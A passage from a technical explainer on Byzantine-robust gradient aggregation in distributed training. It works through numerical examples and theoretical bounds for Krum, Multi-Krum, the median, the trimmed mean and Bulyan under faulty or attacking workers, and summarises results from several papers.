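| 0.8 (honest) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 (honest) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 (honest) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.4 (honest) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Each faulty value | 5,141 | 0.04 |

In case A, 0.9 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, and Krum breaks the tie by the workers' identifiers. Multi-Krum with m = 6 averages the six honest values and returns 1.0. With m = 7, it would have to include one of the faulty values and would return (6 − 50)/7, or about −6.3.

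In case B, four workers send 0.6. Each has three neighbours at distance zero and a fourth, 0.8, at distance 0.2, so its score is only 0.04 and Krum returns 0.6, whether it selects the honest worker's copy or a faulty one. Multi-Krum with m = 6 averages the four copies of 0.6, then 0.8, and either 0.9 or 1.1, which tie for last place, so it returns 0.683 or 0.717. With the software default of m = 4, it would average only the four copies of 0.6 and return 0.6, as Krum does, although in case A it would still return exactly 1.0.

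The mean around the median gives 0.683 in case B. The six values nearest to 0.8 are 0.8, 0.9 and the four copies of 0.6, so the server drops 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, all of which are honest. Choosing the subset of six with the smallest diameter keeps the same six values and gives the same answer.

| Rule | Output in A | Error in A | Output in B | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −16 | 17 | 0.867 | 0.133 |
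| Median | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean (b = 3) | 0.767 | 0.233 | 0.767 | 0.233 |
| Krum | 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 6) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.683 or 0.717 | 0.317 or 0.283 |
| Mean around the median | 1.0 | 0 | 0.683 | 0.317 |

There is no separate row for the geometric median because it equals the ordinary median when there is only one parameter.

Krum, Multi-Krum and the mean around the median have the smallest errors in case A and the largest in case B. All three select values close to other values or to the centre. When the faulty values are far away, only the honest values form a group large and tight enough to be selected. When the faulty values are identical and lie inside the honest range, they form the tightest group, because the honest values differ through sampling noise.

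Krum's result here depends as much on how closely the faulty workers' values agree as on where those values lie. If the three faulty workers sent 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 instead, all three would still be inside the honest range. The value 1.0 would have the lowest Krum score, 0.10, so Krum would return a faulty worker's vector, but its error would be zero.

The median and the trimmed mean give the same answers in both cases because only the ranks of the faulty values matter here. The three faulty values rank lowest whether they equal −50 or 0.6. These rules are therefore no more accurate when the faults are obvious than when they lie at the edge of the honest range.

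The plain average is useless in case A but has the smallest error in case B. Its error is f/n times the distance between the honest mean and the mean of the faulty values. In case B, that is one third of 0.4, or about 0.13.

These results broadly fit Wu and colleagues' classification, which puts the median and the trimmed mean under the weak assumption and Krum and Multi-Krum under the strong one. The mean around the median works one coordinate at a time, like the median, but behaves much more like Multi-Krum, so the difference does not arise because Krum and Multi-Krum compare whole vectors.

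### When the faults are neither far away nor copies

If all three faults have the same value x, and x falls from 0.6 to −50, the median and the trimmed mean do not change, but the average gets steadily worse. Its error is larger than the median's once x is below 0.4, and larger than the trimmed mean's once x is below 0.3.

Krum's output jumps as x changes. When x is between about 0.35 and 0.6, the honest value 0.6 has the lowest score because the three faulty values are close to it. Krum then returns an honest vector, but the faulty values determine which one, and the error is still 0.4. When x is below about 0.35, the faulty values are too far from 0.6 to keep its score the lowest, and Krum switches to 0.9 or 1.1.

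The mean around the median gives its worst result, about 0.63, when x is just above 0.5, compared with 0.683 in case B. The faults are then slightly outside the honest range but still nearer to the median than 1.1 is, so the server keeps all three. An attacker can therefore do more damage here by going slightly beyond the honest values than by copying one.

The honest value farthest from the median is 1.4, at a distance of 0.6. The strong assumption therefore holds when x is below 0.2, and the mean around the median then recovers the honest mean exactly. Multi-Krum with m = 6 may not, because it needs x to be below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.2, a fault still has a lower score than the honest value 1.4, because its distance to the other two faults is zero.

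### The same pattern in training

In *Phocas*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits with twenty workers, six of them faulty. In one test, each faulty worker sent the sum of all the correct gradients multiplied by −10²⁰. Multi-Krum performed almost as well as training without faults, and Krum was slower, but the trimmed mean converged to bad solutions. This matches case A, where Multi-Krum had no error and the trimmed mean had an error of 0.233.

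The trimmed mean fails because the faults are all on one side. If it drops six values at each end, it removes the six faults, which point against the gradient, and the six honest values that point most strongly along it. The average of the remaining eight is too low by roughly two thirds of one honest value's standard deviation, if the honest values follow a normal distribution. This may not matter early in training. Later, when the true gradient in a coordinate becomes smaller than this bias, the trimmed mean points in the wrong direction.

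In another test, the six faulty workers sent random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 200, and training with the trimmed mean was only slightly slower than training without faults. Such noise falls on both sides of the honest values, so trimming removes faults at both ends and discards fewer honest values. Similarly, in the nine-value example, if two faults are at −50 and the third is at +50, the trimmed mean is 0.933 instead of 0.767, and the median is 0.9 instead of 0.8. Both rules depend on how many faults are on each side of the honest values, but not on how far away they are.

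*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* includes the same noise test. With the geometric median and the mean around the median, training progressed as if there were no faults. Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower, and Krum was among the slowest. Krum probably did badly because it returns a single noisy gradient, not because it selected faulty gradients.

### What one parameter cannot show

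The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are identical when the model has one parameter, but they can differ a great deal when it has several. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is also the mean. The geometric median always lies within the convex hull of the received vectors, but the coordinate-wise median may fall outside it.

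The number of parameters, d, also affects the guarantees. Farhadkhani and colleagues bound a rule's aggregation error by λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. λ depends on the rule, n and f, and also on d for rules that work one coordinate at a time. The table gives their bounds for nine workers with three faults, using their variant of Krum and Multi-Krum with one extra neighbour.

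| Rule | λ with one parameter | λ with 24 or more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| Median | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| Mean around the median | 1.00 | 4.90 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 6) | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Geometric median | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Krum | 2.41 | 2.41 |

No deterministic rule can have a λ below f/(n − f), which is 0.5 here. With one parameter, the trimmed mean reaches this limit, so by this measure no deterministic rule has a better worst case, although the trimmed mean was not the best of the six rules in case A or case B. With 24 parameters or more, the order largely reverses, and all three coordinate-wise rules have larger bounds than the three that compare whole vectors.

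These values are upper limits and can be far too pessimistic. In a model with one parameter, the median and the geometric median are the same rule, yet their bounds are 0.75 and 2.15. The table therefore does not prove that Multi-Krum is more accurate than the trimmed mean in a large model.

The example is also misleading about how honest gradients are arranged. In one dimension, some honest values lie near the honest mean, which is why Krum's error in case A was only 0.1. But in the earlier example with independent noise in a million parameters, every honest gradient is about 1,000 from the true gradient and about 1,414 from every other honest gradient, so Krum has no honest vector near the centre to return.

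A single faulty worker can exploit the lack of honest gradients near the true gradient. If it sends a vector 500 away from the true gradient, in a direction unrelated to the noise, that vector is about √(1,000² + 500²) ≈ 1,118 from each honest gradient, which is less than the distance between any two honest ones. Krum therefore selects it, even though no other faulty vector is nearby. The selected vector is closer to the true gradient than an honest one would have been in that step, but the faulty worker can repeat the same error at every step, whereas honest noise keeps changing direction.

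## What the rules assume about honest gradients

A robust rule can return a poor update even when every worker is honest. The plain mean of independent honest gradients approaches the true gradient as the number of workers grows, provided their variance is finite. The median, the geometric median and Krum return a central vector instead, and the centre of a distribution can be far from its mean. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) call these rules "middle-seekers" in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, and prove that they can miss the optimum with any number of workers, in simple convex problems where ordinary averaging succeeds.

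### Normal noise

Normal noise is the easiest case. It is symmetric, so its median equals its mean, and both rules settle on the true gradient as n grows. The median gets there more slowly. For n independent values, the variance of the median is about 1/(4n·p²) when n is large, where p is the probability density at the centre. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, p is 1/(σ√(2π)), so

variance of the median ≈ (π/2) · σ²/n ≈ 1.57 · σ²/n,

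compared with σ²/n for the mean. The median of forty honest gradients is therefore about as accurate as the mean of twenty-five. In the earlier example with a million parameters and independent noise of standard deviation 1, the mean of forty gradients is about 158 from the true gradient and the median about 198. A single worker's gradient, which is all that Krum returns, is about 1,000 away.

The trimmed mean's variance falls between those of the mean and the median. It is about 1.06 times the mean's variance if the server drops a tenth of the values at each end, and about 1.20 times if it drops a quarter.

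These figures depend on the noise being normal. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median has half the variance of the mean.

### Skewed noise

Suppose ten honest workers send gradients for one parameter. Eight have only common examples in their mini-batches and send −1, while two have drawn a rare example and send 9. The mean is (−8 + 18)/10 = 1, but the median and Krum both give −1, so they move the parameter by the right amount in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean gives 0.25 if the server drops one value at each end, and −1 if it drops two. Adding workers would not change the median if about a fifth of them still drew rare examples.

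Skewness also causes errors when the distribution has a single smooth tail. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which gradients have density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, with a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.75 and a median of about 1.26. With thirteen workers, the sample mean has a typical error of about 0.24, as large as the gap between the median and the true mean. Adding workers reduces the sample mean's error but doesn't change the gap.

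### Error rates of the median and the trimmed mean

Larger samples on each worker reduce skewness, because an average of many gradients is closer to normally distributed than a single gradient. If one example's gradient follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, its median is 0.69. The average over 100 examples still has mean 1, but its median is about 0.997. The gap between mean and median shrinks from 0.31 to 0.003, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

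Yin and colleagues work out what this means for training when each of n workers holds s examples from one common distribution and computes its gradient on them. (They write m for the number of workers and n for the number of examples per worker.) The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, and assumes that the trimmed mean drops a number of values proportional to f.

| | Median | Trimmed mean |
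|---|---|---|
| Error after training | (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s | (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) |
| Condition on one example's gradient | Bounded variance and absolute skewness | Sub-exponential in every coordinate |
| What the server must know about f | Nothing | An upper bound |

For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at least as much as some parabola, the error is the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones. For a non-convex loss, such as that of a neural network, the same rates bound the length of the remaining gradient.

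- (f/n)/√s is the effect of the faulty workers. One worker's gradient has a typical error of order 1/√s, and a share f/n of faulty workers can shift the output by about that share of it.
- 1/√(ns) is the ordinary sampling error from ns examples, which would remain without any faults.
- 1/s is the median's bias from skewness. More workers do not reduce it, but more examples per worker do.

With forty workers, four of them faulty, and 25 examples per worker, the three terms are 0.02, 0.032 and 0.04, so the third term, which comes from skewness, is the largest. With 400 examples per worker they are 0.005, 0.008 and 0.0025, and the skewness term is the smallest. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the first two terms. The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible rate for strongly convex losses, and the median matches it once the number of examples per worker is at least of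 the order of the number of workers.

The trimmed mean needs a stricter condition than the median. It requires sub-exponential gradients, meaning that the chance of a value far from the mean falls at least exponentially with distance. The median needs only a limit S on the absolute skewness, E|X − EX|³ divided by the variance to the power 3/2. This quantity is positive even for symmetric noise, about 1.6 for a normal distribution, and bounding it limits heavy tails as much as asymmetry. Neither guarantee covers the density 3/x⁴, which has infinite absolute skewness and is not sub-exponential.

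The median's guarantee also requires

f/n + √(d · log(…)/(n − f)) + 0.47 · S/√s < 1/2,

where the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. The middle term alone means that there must be more than four honest workers per parameter, multiplied by the logarithm. For a model with a million parameters, that is millions of workers. The last term can be just as demanding. In a linear regression example, Yin and colleagues show that S is at most 480, and with that value each worker would need more than 200,000 examples.

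Their experiment suggests that the median works well even when these limits are not met. They trained a logistic regression model to recognise handwritten digits with forty workers, each holding 1,500 examples. Such a model normally has 7,850 parameters, far too many for the theorem. Two of the workers trained on false labels, which produced wrong gradients of moderate size. Accuracy was 76.8% with the mean, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% for the mean without faults. With so many examples per worker, the rates predict little harm from skewness.

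### Gradients that form separate groups

In Karimireddy and colleagues' simplest example, an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, and with 1,001 workers the mean is typically within about 0.03 of it. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, so their error is 1 however many workers there are.

In this example, the majority changes at random between steps, so the errors tend to cancel over time. They don't cancel if the same group is usually larger. When the probability of +1 is 0.6, the true gradient is 0.2, but the median of many workers' gradients is almost always +1.

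Karimireddy and colleagues produced a similar failure in training. They used sixteen honest workers and a set of handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. Each worker computed its gradient on a single example, so gradients from the same class were close together and far from those of other classes. The median, geometric median and Krum followed the gradients from the two most common classes and ignored those from the other eight. Accuracy stopped at about 75%, the share of those two classes in the data.

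The trimmed mean did not have this problem, but the result may be weak evidence about trimming. The paper defines the rule to drop a number of values that depends on the share of faulty workers. That share was zero, so if the experiment followed the definition, the rule dropped no values and was the same as the mean.

The researchers advise caution with rules that look for the middle of the gradients when batches are small, classes are imbalanced or the task involves language, where heavy-tailed noise is common. They think these rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise is then nearly normally distributed.

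### Noise that is large compared with the true gradient

As noted earlier, Krum's original guarantee holds only if the true gradient is longer than η(n, f) times the typical error of an honest gradient, √d · σ. This is a variance-to-norm condition, because it compares the spread of the gradients with the length of their mean. It does not require the noise to be normal. Blanchard and colleagues give the factor η as follows:

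η(n, f)² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)].

For fifty workers with ten faults, η is the 19.6 mentioned earlier.

Larger batches reduce the error only slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the error of a single example's gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient. Averaging over s examples divides the error by √s, so √s must exceed 196, and each worker needs about 38,600 examples per step. If the true gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its length, each worker needs a hundred times as many examples, or nearly four million.

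The condition is sufficient for Krum's guarantee but not necessary for Krum to work. With f = 0, the formula gives η = √(2n), which is 10 for fifty workers and rises as honest workers join. Adding honest workers probably does not make Krum worse in this way, so the growth more likely comes from the proof than from Krum itself.

### Workers with different data

So far all honest workers have drawn their examples from one distribution. For workers with different data, the usual assumption, called bounded heterogeneity, is that for some number G and every parameter vector x,

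the average of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² over the honest workers is at most G²,

where Lᵢ is worker i's loss and L is the average honest loss.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested several rules under such differences. They again used digits with some classes much rarer than others, and twenty non-faulty workers. The table compares the rules' accuracy when all workers draw from the same distribution with their accuracy when workers hold different data.

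| Rule | Same distribution | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

Models trained with the three robust rules learned only the two or three most common classes. The proposed explanation is that no single worker's gradient is representative when each worker holds different data. If eleven workers always send −1 and ten always send +1, the mean is about −0.05, but the median is −1 at every step. Because the majority never changes, the median's errors do not cancel across steps, and larger batches do not help.

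A single limit G is often unrealistic, because differences between gradients can grow with distance from the optimum. If half the workers have the loss x²/2 and half have 3x²/2, their gradients are x and 3x, and the difference is unbounded. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) therefore uses a bound with two constants, G² + B²‖∇L(x)‖². In this example, G is 0 and B² is 1/4, because each gradient is |x| away from the average of 2x.

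The second constant lowers the share of faults that any algorithm can tolerate. Instead of one half, the limit is

f/n ≤ 1/(B² + 2).

The limit on the share of faulty workers is 44% in the example with two losses, 33% if B² is 1, and 10% if B² is 8. For strongly convex losses, the paper gives a worst-case value of B² that depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. With a ratio of 100, B² could be as high as 198, and the limit would be one faulty worker in 200. B² may be much lower on real data.

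### An error that no amount of training removes

Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter x, and one of them is faulty. Nine workers send x, the gradient of a loss with its minimum at 0. The tenth sends x − 1, the gradient of a loss with its minimum at 1.

- If the tenth worker is faulty, the honest workers all agree, and the best parameter is 0.
- If one of the other nine is faulty and merely copies its neighbours, the tenth is an honest worker with unusual data. The best parameter for the nine honest workers is then 1/9.

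The server receives the same gradients in both cases, however long it trains. Any value it settles on is at least 1/18 from the best parameter in one of them.

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove more generally that, for any algorithm, there are honest losses for which the expected squared length of the remaining gradient is at least of order (f/n) · G². More steps or computation cannot lower this bound. It is zero if there are no faults or no heterogeneity, and a good aggregation rule should come close to it.

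### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues introduced a measure of how close a rule comes. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over S),

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The inequality has to hold for every such set, because the server does not know which workers are honest. If κ is 4, for example, the aggregation error is at most twice the typical distance between an honest vector and the honest mean.

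No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/8 for the ten workers with f = 1. When x is 0, nine of them send 0 and the tenth sends −1. If the tenth is faulty, the honest variance is zero, so the inequality forces the rule to return exactly 0. If the tenth is honest and one of the others is faulty, the rule receives the same inputs and still returns 0, but the honest mean is −1/9 and the variance is 8/81. The squared error is then 1/81, so κ must be at least 1/8.

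Any number that satisfies the inequality counts as a κ, so a large value may reflect a weak proof rather than a weak rule. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the smallest number that works and look for upper and lower bounds on it. The table gives the ranges for fifty workers, using the variant of Krum with one extra neighbour and a Multi-Krum that averages n − f vectors.

| Rule | Upper bound on κ* | Range for f = 5 | Range for f = 20 |
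|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (b = f) | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.13 to 0.84 | 2 to 36 |
| Multi-Krum | (n − f)/(n − 2f) · A² | 0.50 to 2.62 | 2 to 17.3 |
| Median, geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.14 to 5.06 | 4 to 36 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.14 to 6.56 | 4 to 17.5 |

In the row for Multi-Krum, A is √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f). The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum from Bareilles and colleagues.

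Bareilles and colleagues reduced the constant for Krum only slightly, from the 6 still used in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) to (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83. Their bound for Multi-Krum improves more. When faults are rare, it falls below Krum's once the server averages about 17% of the vectors, and it is lowest at m = n − f.

Bareilles and colleagues derive Krum's lower bound by placing slightly fewer than half of the vectors at one point and the rest at another. With 50 workers and 20 faults, 24 vectors are at 1 and 26 at 0, so Krum returns 0. The 30 honest workers may be the 24 at 1 and six of those at 0. Their mean is then 0.8 and their variance 0.16, which gives κ* ≥ 0.64/0.16 = 4. This arrangement is almost the same as in the +1 and −1 example. The median and the geometric median also return 0 here, so the lower bound applies to both. Bareilles and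 colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of these two rules and the trimmed mean.

With five faults, the trimmed mean's upper bound of 0.84 is below the lower bound of 1.14 for Krum and both medians, so its worst case is better by this measure. With twenty faults, all the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not establish a ranking.

The difference is clearest as f approaches zero, when the trimmed mean becomes the plain mean and its κ* falls to zero. For the two medians and Krum, κ* stays close to 1 with many workers, because they can miss the mean of two separate groups of gradients even when no worker is faulty. A rule can have this weakness even if its breakdown point is one half. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compares rules by both breakdown point and robustness coefficient.

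None of these bounds depends on the dimension d, although the bounds of Farhadkhani and colleagues did for rules that work one coordinate at a time. Both sides of the κ inequality are sums over coordinates, so if it holds in each coordinate, it holds for the whole vector. The λ of Farhadkhani and colleagues compares the error with the largest distance between two honest vectors, which is not a sum over coordinates.

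*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) uses a stricter version of κ, which replaces the total variance with the variance in the direction where the honest vectors vary most. The best possible coefficient is again of order f/n. SMEA achieves this by averaging the subset of n − f vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Finding that subset exactly requires examining every subset of n − f vectors, as in the search for the smallest diameter.

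The stricter version can matter less than the number of parameters suggests. In the example with five faults, the 45 honest vectors vary in at most 44 independent directions, so the largest variance along any one direction is at least 1/44 of the total. Even with a billion parameters, the stricter bound on the error is smaller by a factor of at most √44, or about 6.6.

### How κ and heterogeneity limit training

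Suppose the honest workers send full gradients without sampling noise, and let e be the aggregation error in one step. Let K be the smoothness constant of the loss, which limits how fast its gradient can change. With a step size of 1/K,

new loss ≤ old loss − (‖∇L‖² − e²)/(2K).

The loss is certain to fall as long as the true gradient is longer than the aggregation error e. By the definitions of κ and G, e² is at most κG², so progress is guaranteed until ‖∇L‖ falls to √κ · G. After that, the faulty workers may be able to prevent further progress.

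The server cannot measure the honest gradient, so it returns the model at which its own aggregate was shortest. For this model, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T steps

‖∇L‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4K(L(x₀) − L*)/T,

where L(x₀) is the initial loss and L* is the lowest possible loss. The second term vanishes with more training, but the first remains. With five faults among fifty workers, the upper bounds on κ allow a remaining gradient of 4.5G for the median and 1.8G for the trimmed mean. A rule with the smallest possible κ would still allow 0.7G. When workers use mini-batches and send running averages of their gradients, the corresponding term is 36κG², and the guarantee holds only on average.

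A model with enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data may avoid this limit. Each honest worker's gradient is zero at the optimum, so the gradients agree there even if the data differ. G is then 0, and only B remains. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in the bucketing paper that training can then reach a point with zero gradient despite faulty workers if B² is below 1/(60c · f/n), where c is a constant that depends on the rule.

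They consider this kind of model typical of modern deep learning, but the constants they could prove make the condition on B very strict. For centred clipping, a rule that shortens distant vectors before averaging, their 2021 paper gives c = 4,000. With a tenth of the workers faulty, B² would have to be below about 0.00004, so the honest gradients would have to be almost identical throughout training. They note that they did not try to make c small, so the rule may tolerate much larger differences than the proof allows.

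## Why deviations hidden among honest gradients do lasting harm

In a single step, a fault hidden among honest gradients changes the update by about as much as sampling noise does. Sampling noise does little damage because it points in a new direction at every step and largely cancels out. But faulty workers can push the update in the same direction throughout training, so their small errors add up.

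### How a small bias accumulates

Suppose fifty workers train a model with one parameter, and the sampling noise in each gradient has a standard deviation of 1. Forty workers are honest. The other ten add 0.5 to the gradient they compute from data before sending it. Their values don't stand out, because about 31% of honest values are more than 0.5 above the true gradient.

The ten workers bias the plain mean of all fifty gradients by 0.1, and the noise in that mean has a standard deviation of 0.14. Over t steps, the bias adds up to 0.1·t, but the noise adds up to only about 0.14·√t, because independent errors partly cancel. Multiplying these sums by the step size gives their effect on the parameter.

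| Steps | Total from the bias | Typical total from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 14 |

A bias b overtakes noise of standard deviation s after about (s/b)² steps, which is two steps in this example. The median would not help, since its bias here is also about 0.1.

This calculation leaves out the true gradient, which pushes the parameter back toward the minimum. If the loss is μx²/2, where μ is its curvature, the true gradient is μx. The parameter drifts until μx balances the bias b, at a distance b/μ from the minimum, where the loss is b²/(2μ) above its lowest value. With a bias of 0.1, the parameter settles 0.1 from the minimum if μ is 1, but 10 away if μ is 0.01. Smaller steps reduce the effect of noise but don't change this distance.

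A better aggregation rule cannot remove the error entirely if it treats each step's gradients as an unlabelled set. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this in their 2021 paper with two situations that look the same to the server:

- All workers are honest, but at each step a few of them draw a rare example with an extreme gradient. The best parameter takes these examples into account.
- The honest workers all send the same gradient, and faulty workers send the values that rare examples would have produced. The best parameter ignores them.

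Suppose a rare example has a 2% chance of appearing, and its gradient is 7.1σ below the others, where σ is the standard deviation of an honest gradient. It lowers the honest mean by 0.14σ, so the best parameters with and without the example are 0.14σ/μ apart. Any parameters the server chooses are wrong in at least one of these two cases. In general, the excess loss can be of order (f/n)·σ²/μ, provided there are enough workers. This applies to the medians, the trimmed mean and Krum, even when all honest workers draw from the same data.

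A server could tell the two situations apart by recording who sent the extreme values, because rare examples reach different workers at different steps while the faulty workers stay the same. Momentum, a running average of each worker's gradients, uses this difference. But if the faulty workers can change at each step, the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

### Why the update can reverse near a minimum

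A small enough step lowers the loss only if the update has a positive inner product with the true gradient. With one parameter, the two must have the same sign. In the example above, the average update has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient is between −0.1 and 0. If the model has reached the minimum, the faulty workers push it away.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that a limit on the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean is therefore not enough. They give two small examples:

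- Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two faulty workers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median is −0.1.
- Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three faulty workers all send −0.1. The honest mean is 0.22, but Krum returns −0.1.

The faults in the first example are far away, but hiding them would not help the median, which would still be −0.1 if both faulty workers sent −0.2. In the second example, the faults are closer to the median than three of the six honest values, and Krum selects them because they are identical. The median of the nine values is 0.02 and their mean is 0.11, so both still have the correct sign.

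The median reverses sooner when more workers are faulty. Suppose 12 of 25 workers are faulty and all send values below the honest ones. The median is then the smallest of the 13 honest values, which for normal noise is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the true gradient. The average update therefore reverses once a positive true gradient falls below 1.67 standard deviations. With five faulty workers, it reverses only once the gradient falls below about 0.31 standard deviations.

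Xie and colleagues prove a more cautious threshold of σ/√(n − f − 1) for the case where the faulty workers are one short of half. With 13 honest workers, the threshold is 0.29σ. Their theorem is slightly too broad, because a faulty minority cannot make the median negative if the noise is so skewed that no honest value is ever negative. It is still a useful warning for roughly symmetric noise, since the true gradient shrinks during training and sampling noise usually does not.

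They also tested the median and Krum on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 25 workers. The attack began after training had made some progress, and the faulty workers sent vectors pointing against the honest mean. With 12 faulty workers, training with the median failed whether these vectors were long or short. With 11 faulty workers, Krum failed when the vectors were short but rejected them when they were ten times as long as the honest mean.

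Training with the median also stalled when the 12 faulty workers sent only zeros, because the median of a coordinate is then zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. In Blanchard and colleagues' setup, the server uses a zero vector for any worker that sends nothing, so 12 crashed workers would have the same effect even without an attacker.

Earlier tests had missed these failures. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum only with very long reversed vectors. Yin and colleagues had tested the median with false labels, which, according to Xie and colleagues, probably produced faulty values on both sides of the honest ones. The attacks in *Fall of Empires* use nearly the largest number of faulty workers that the rules allow, so we can learn little from them about what happens with a few faults. Researchers still test for this weakness. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning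 in the Wild* (2026) includes such an attack in its benchmark for training on devices that keep their own data.

### How one coordinate can hide a large error

The error that a faulty vector can hide in a single coordinate can grow with √d, the square root of the number of parameters.

Suppose the noise in each of the d coordinates is independent and has standard deviation s. Two honest gradients each contain their own noise, so the squared distance between them is about 2ds². A vector equal to the honest mean has almost no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is only about ds². If a faulty worker adds an error γ to one coordinate of that mean, the squared distance becomes

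ds² + γ².

This is below 2ds² as long as γ is less than √d·s. With a million parameters, one coordinate can therefore be wrong by up to 1,000 standard deviations while the vector stays as close to the honest gradients as they are to each other. The error of 900 in the earlier example was just inside this limit.

El Mhamdi and colleagues obtain the same dependence on √d with slightly different approximations. For Krum with the minimum number of workers, they estimate that the margin is larger by a further factor of about √f, because identical faulty vectors lower each other's scores. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate would expose a single large error, but faulty workers could instead shift every coordinate by a small amount.

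One wrong parameter can cause lasting damage because it can move the model into a region that ordinary training rarely reaches, and gradient descent may not lead back out. In one test with handwritten digits, 27 of 57 workers were faulty for the first 50 of 1,000 training rounds. With Krum, and with a rule that returns the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others, the model was still useless after the remaining 950 rounds without an attack.

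But the damage depended on the step size. In another digit test, with nine faulty workers out of 39, both rules failed when the initial step size was 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, although training was slower.

### How Bulyan limits errors in single coordinates

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to close this gap. They named it after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. Bulyan first selects whole vectors, usually with Krum, and then combines them one coordinate at a time:

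1. The server runs Krum on the n received vectors and moves the selected vector into a separate set.
2. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until the set contains n − 2f of them.
3. For each parameter, it finds the median of the values in the set.
4. It averages the n − 4f values nearest to that median and joins the results into one vector.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so with 39 workers it can tolerate at most nine faulty ones. With nine faulty workers, it selects 21 vectors and averages only three values for each parameter.

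The requirement ensures that the selected set contains at least 2f + 3 vectors. At most f of them are faulty, so honest vectors are a majority and the median in every coordinate lies within the honest range. In the last step, the server drops the 2f values farthest from the median in each coordinate. A faulty value can survive only if it is at least as close to the median as every dropped value, and at least f + 1 of those are honest, so a single huge error cannot survive.

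The paper also claims that n ≥ 4f + 3 leaves at least 2f + 3 vectors for each run of Krum, as Krum's proof requires. This appears to be wrong, since the last two runs have only 2f + 2 and 2f + 1 vectors. The argument about single coordinates still holds, because it requires only an honest majority in the selected set.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan's output differs from an honest gradient by an expected distance of order σ/√d in each coordinate, where σ is the size of the noise in the whole vector. If the noise is spread evenly, σ/√d is the noise per coordinate, called s above. Bulyan thus reduces the possible error in one coordinate from about √d·s to about s. In their tests with 30 honest and nine faulty workers, Bulyan performed as well as averaging only the honest gradients, on both digits and photographs.

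But the guarantee allows an error of about s in every coordinate. Over d coordinates, these errors add up to a vector of length √d·s, as long as the noise in a whole honest gradient. The guarantee also assumes that all honest workers draw from the same distribution, and does not ensure that the output has the correct sign. Because Bulyan does not use previous steps, the lower bound of order (f/n)·σ²/μ applies to it too.

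Limits on individual coordinates have a similar weakness in networks without a central server. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule based on the range of values in each coordinate, and proves that it approximates the geometric median of the honest vectors only to within a factor of 2√d for d parameters, or 2,000 for a million.

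### What a shift of one standard deviation did

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, tested small errors spread over all coordinates, using 51 workers with the same kind of data. The faulty workers estimated the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients from their own data, so they did not need to see what the honest workers sent. They then all sent the same values, shifted from the mean by a fixed number of standard deviations in every coordinate.

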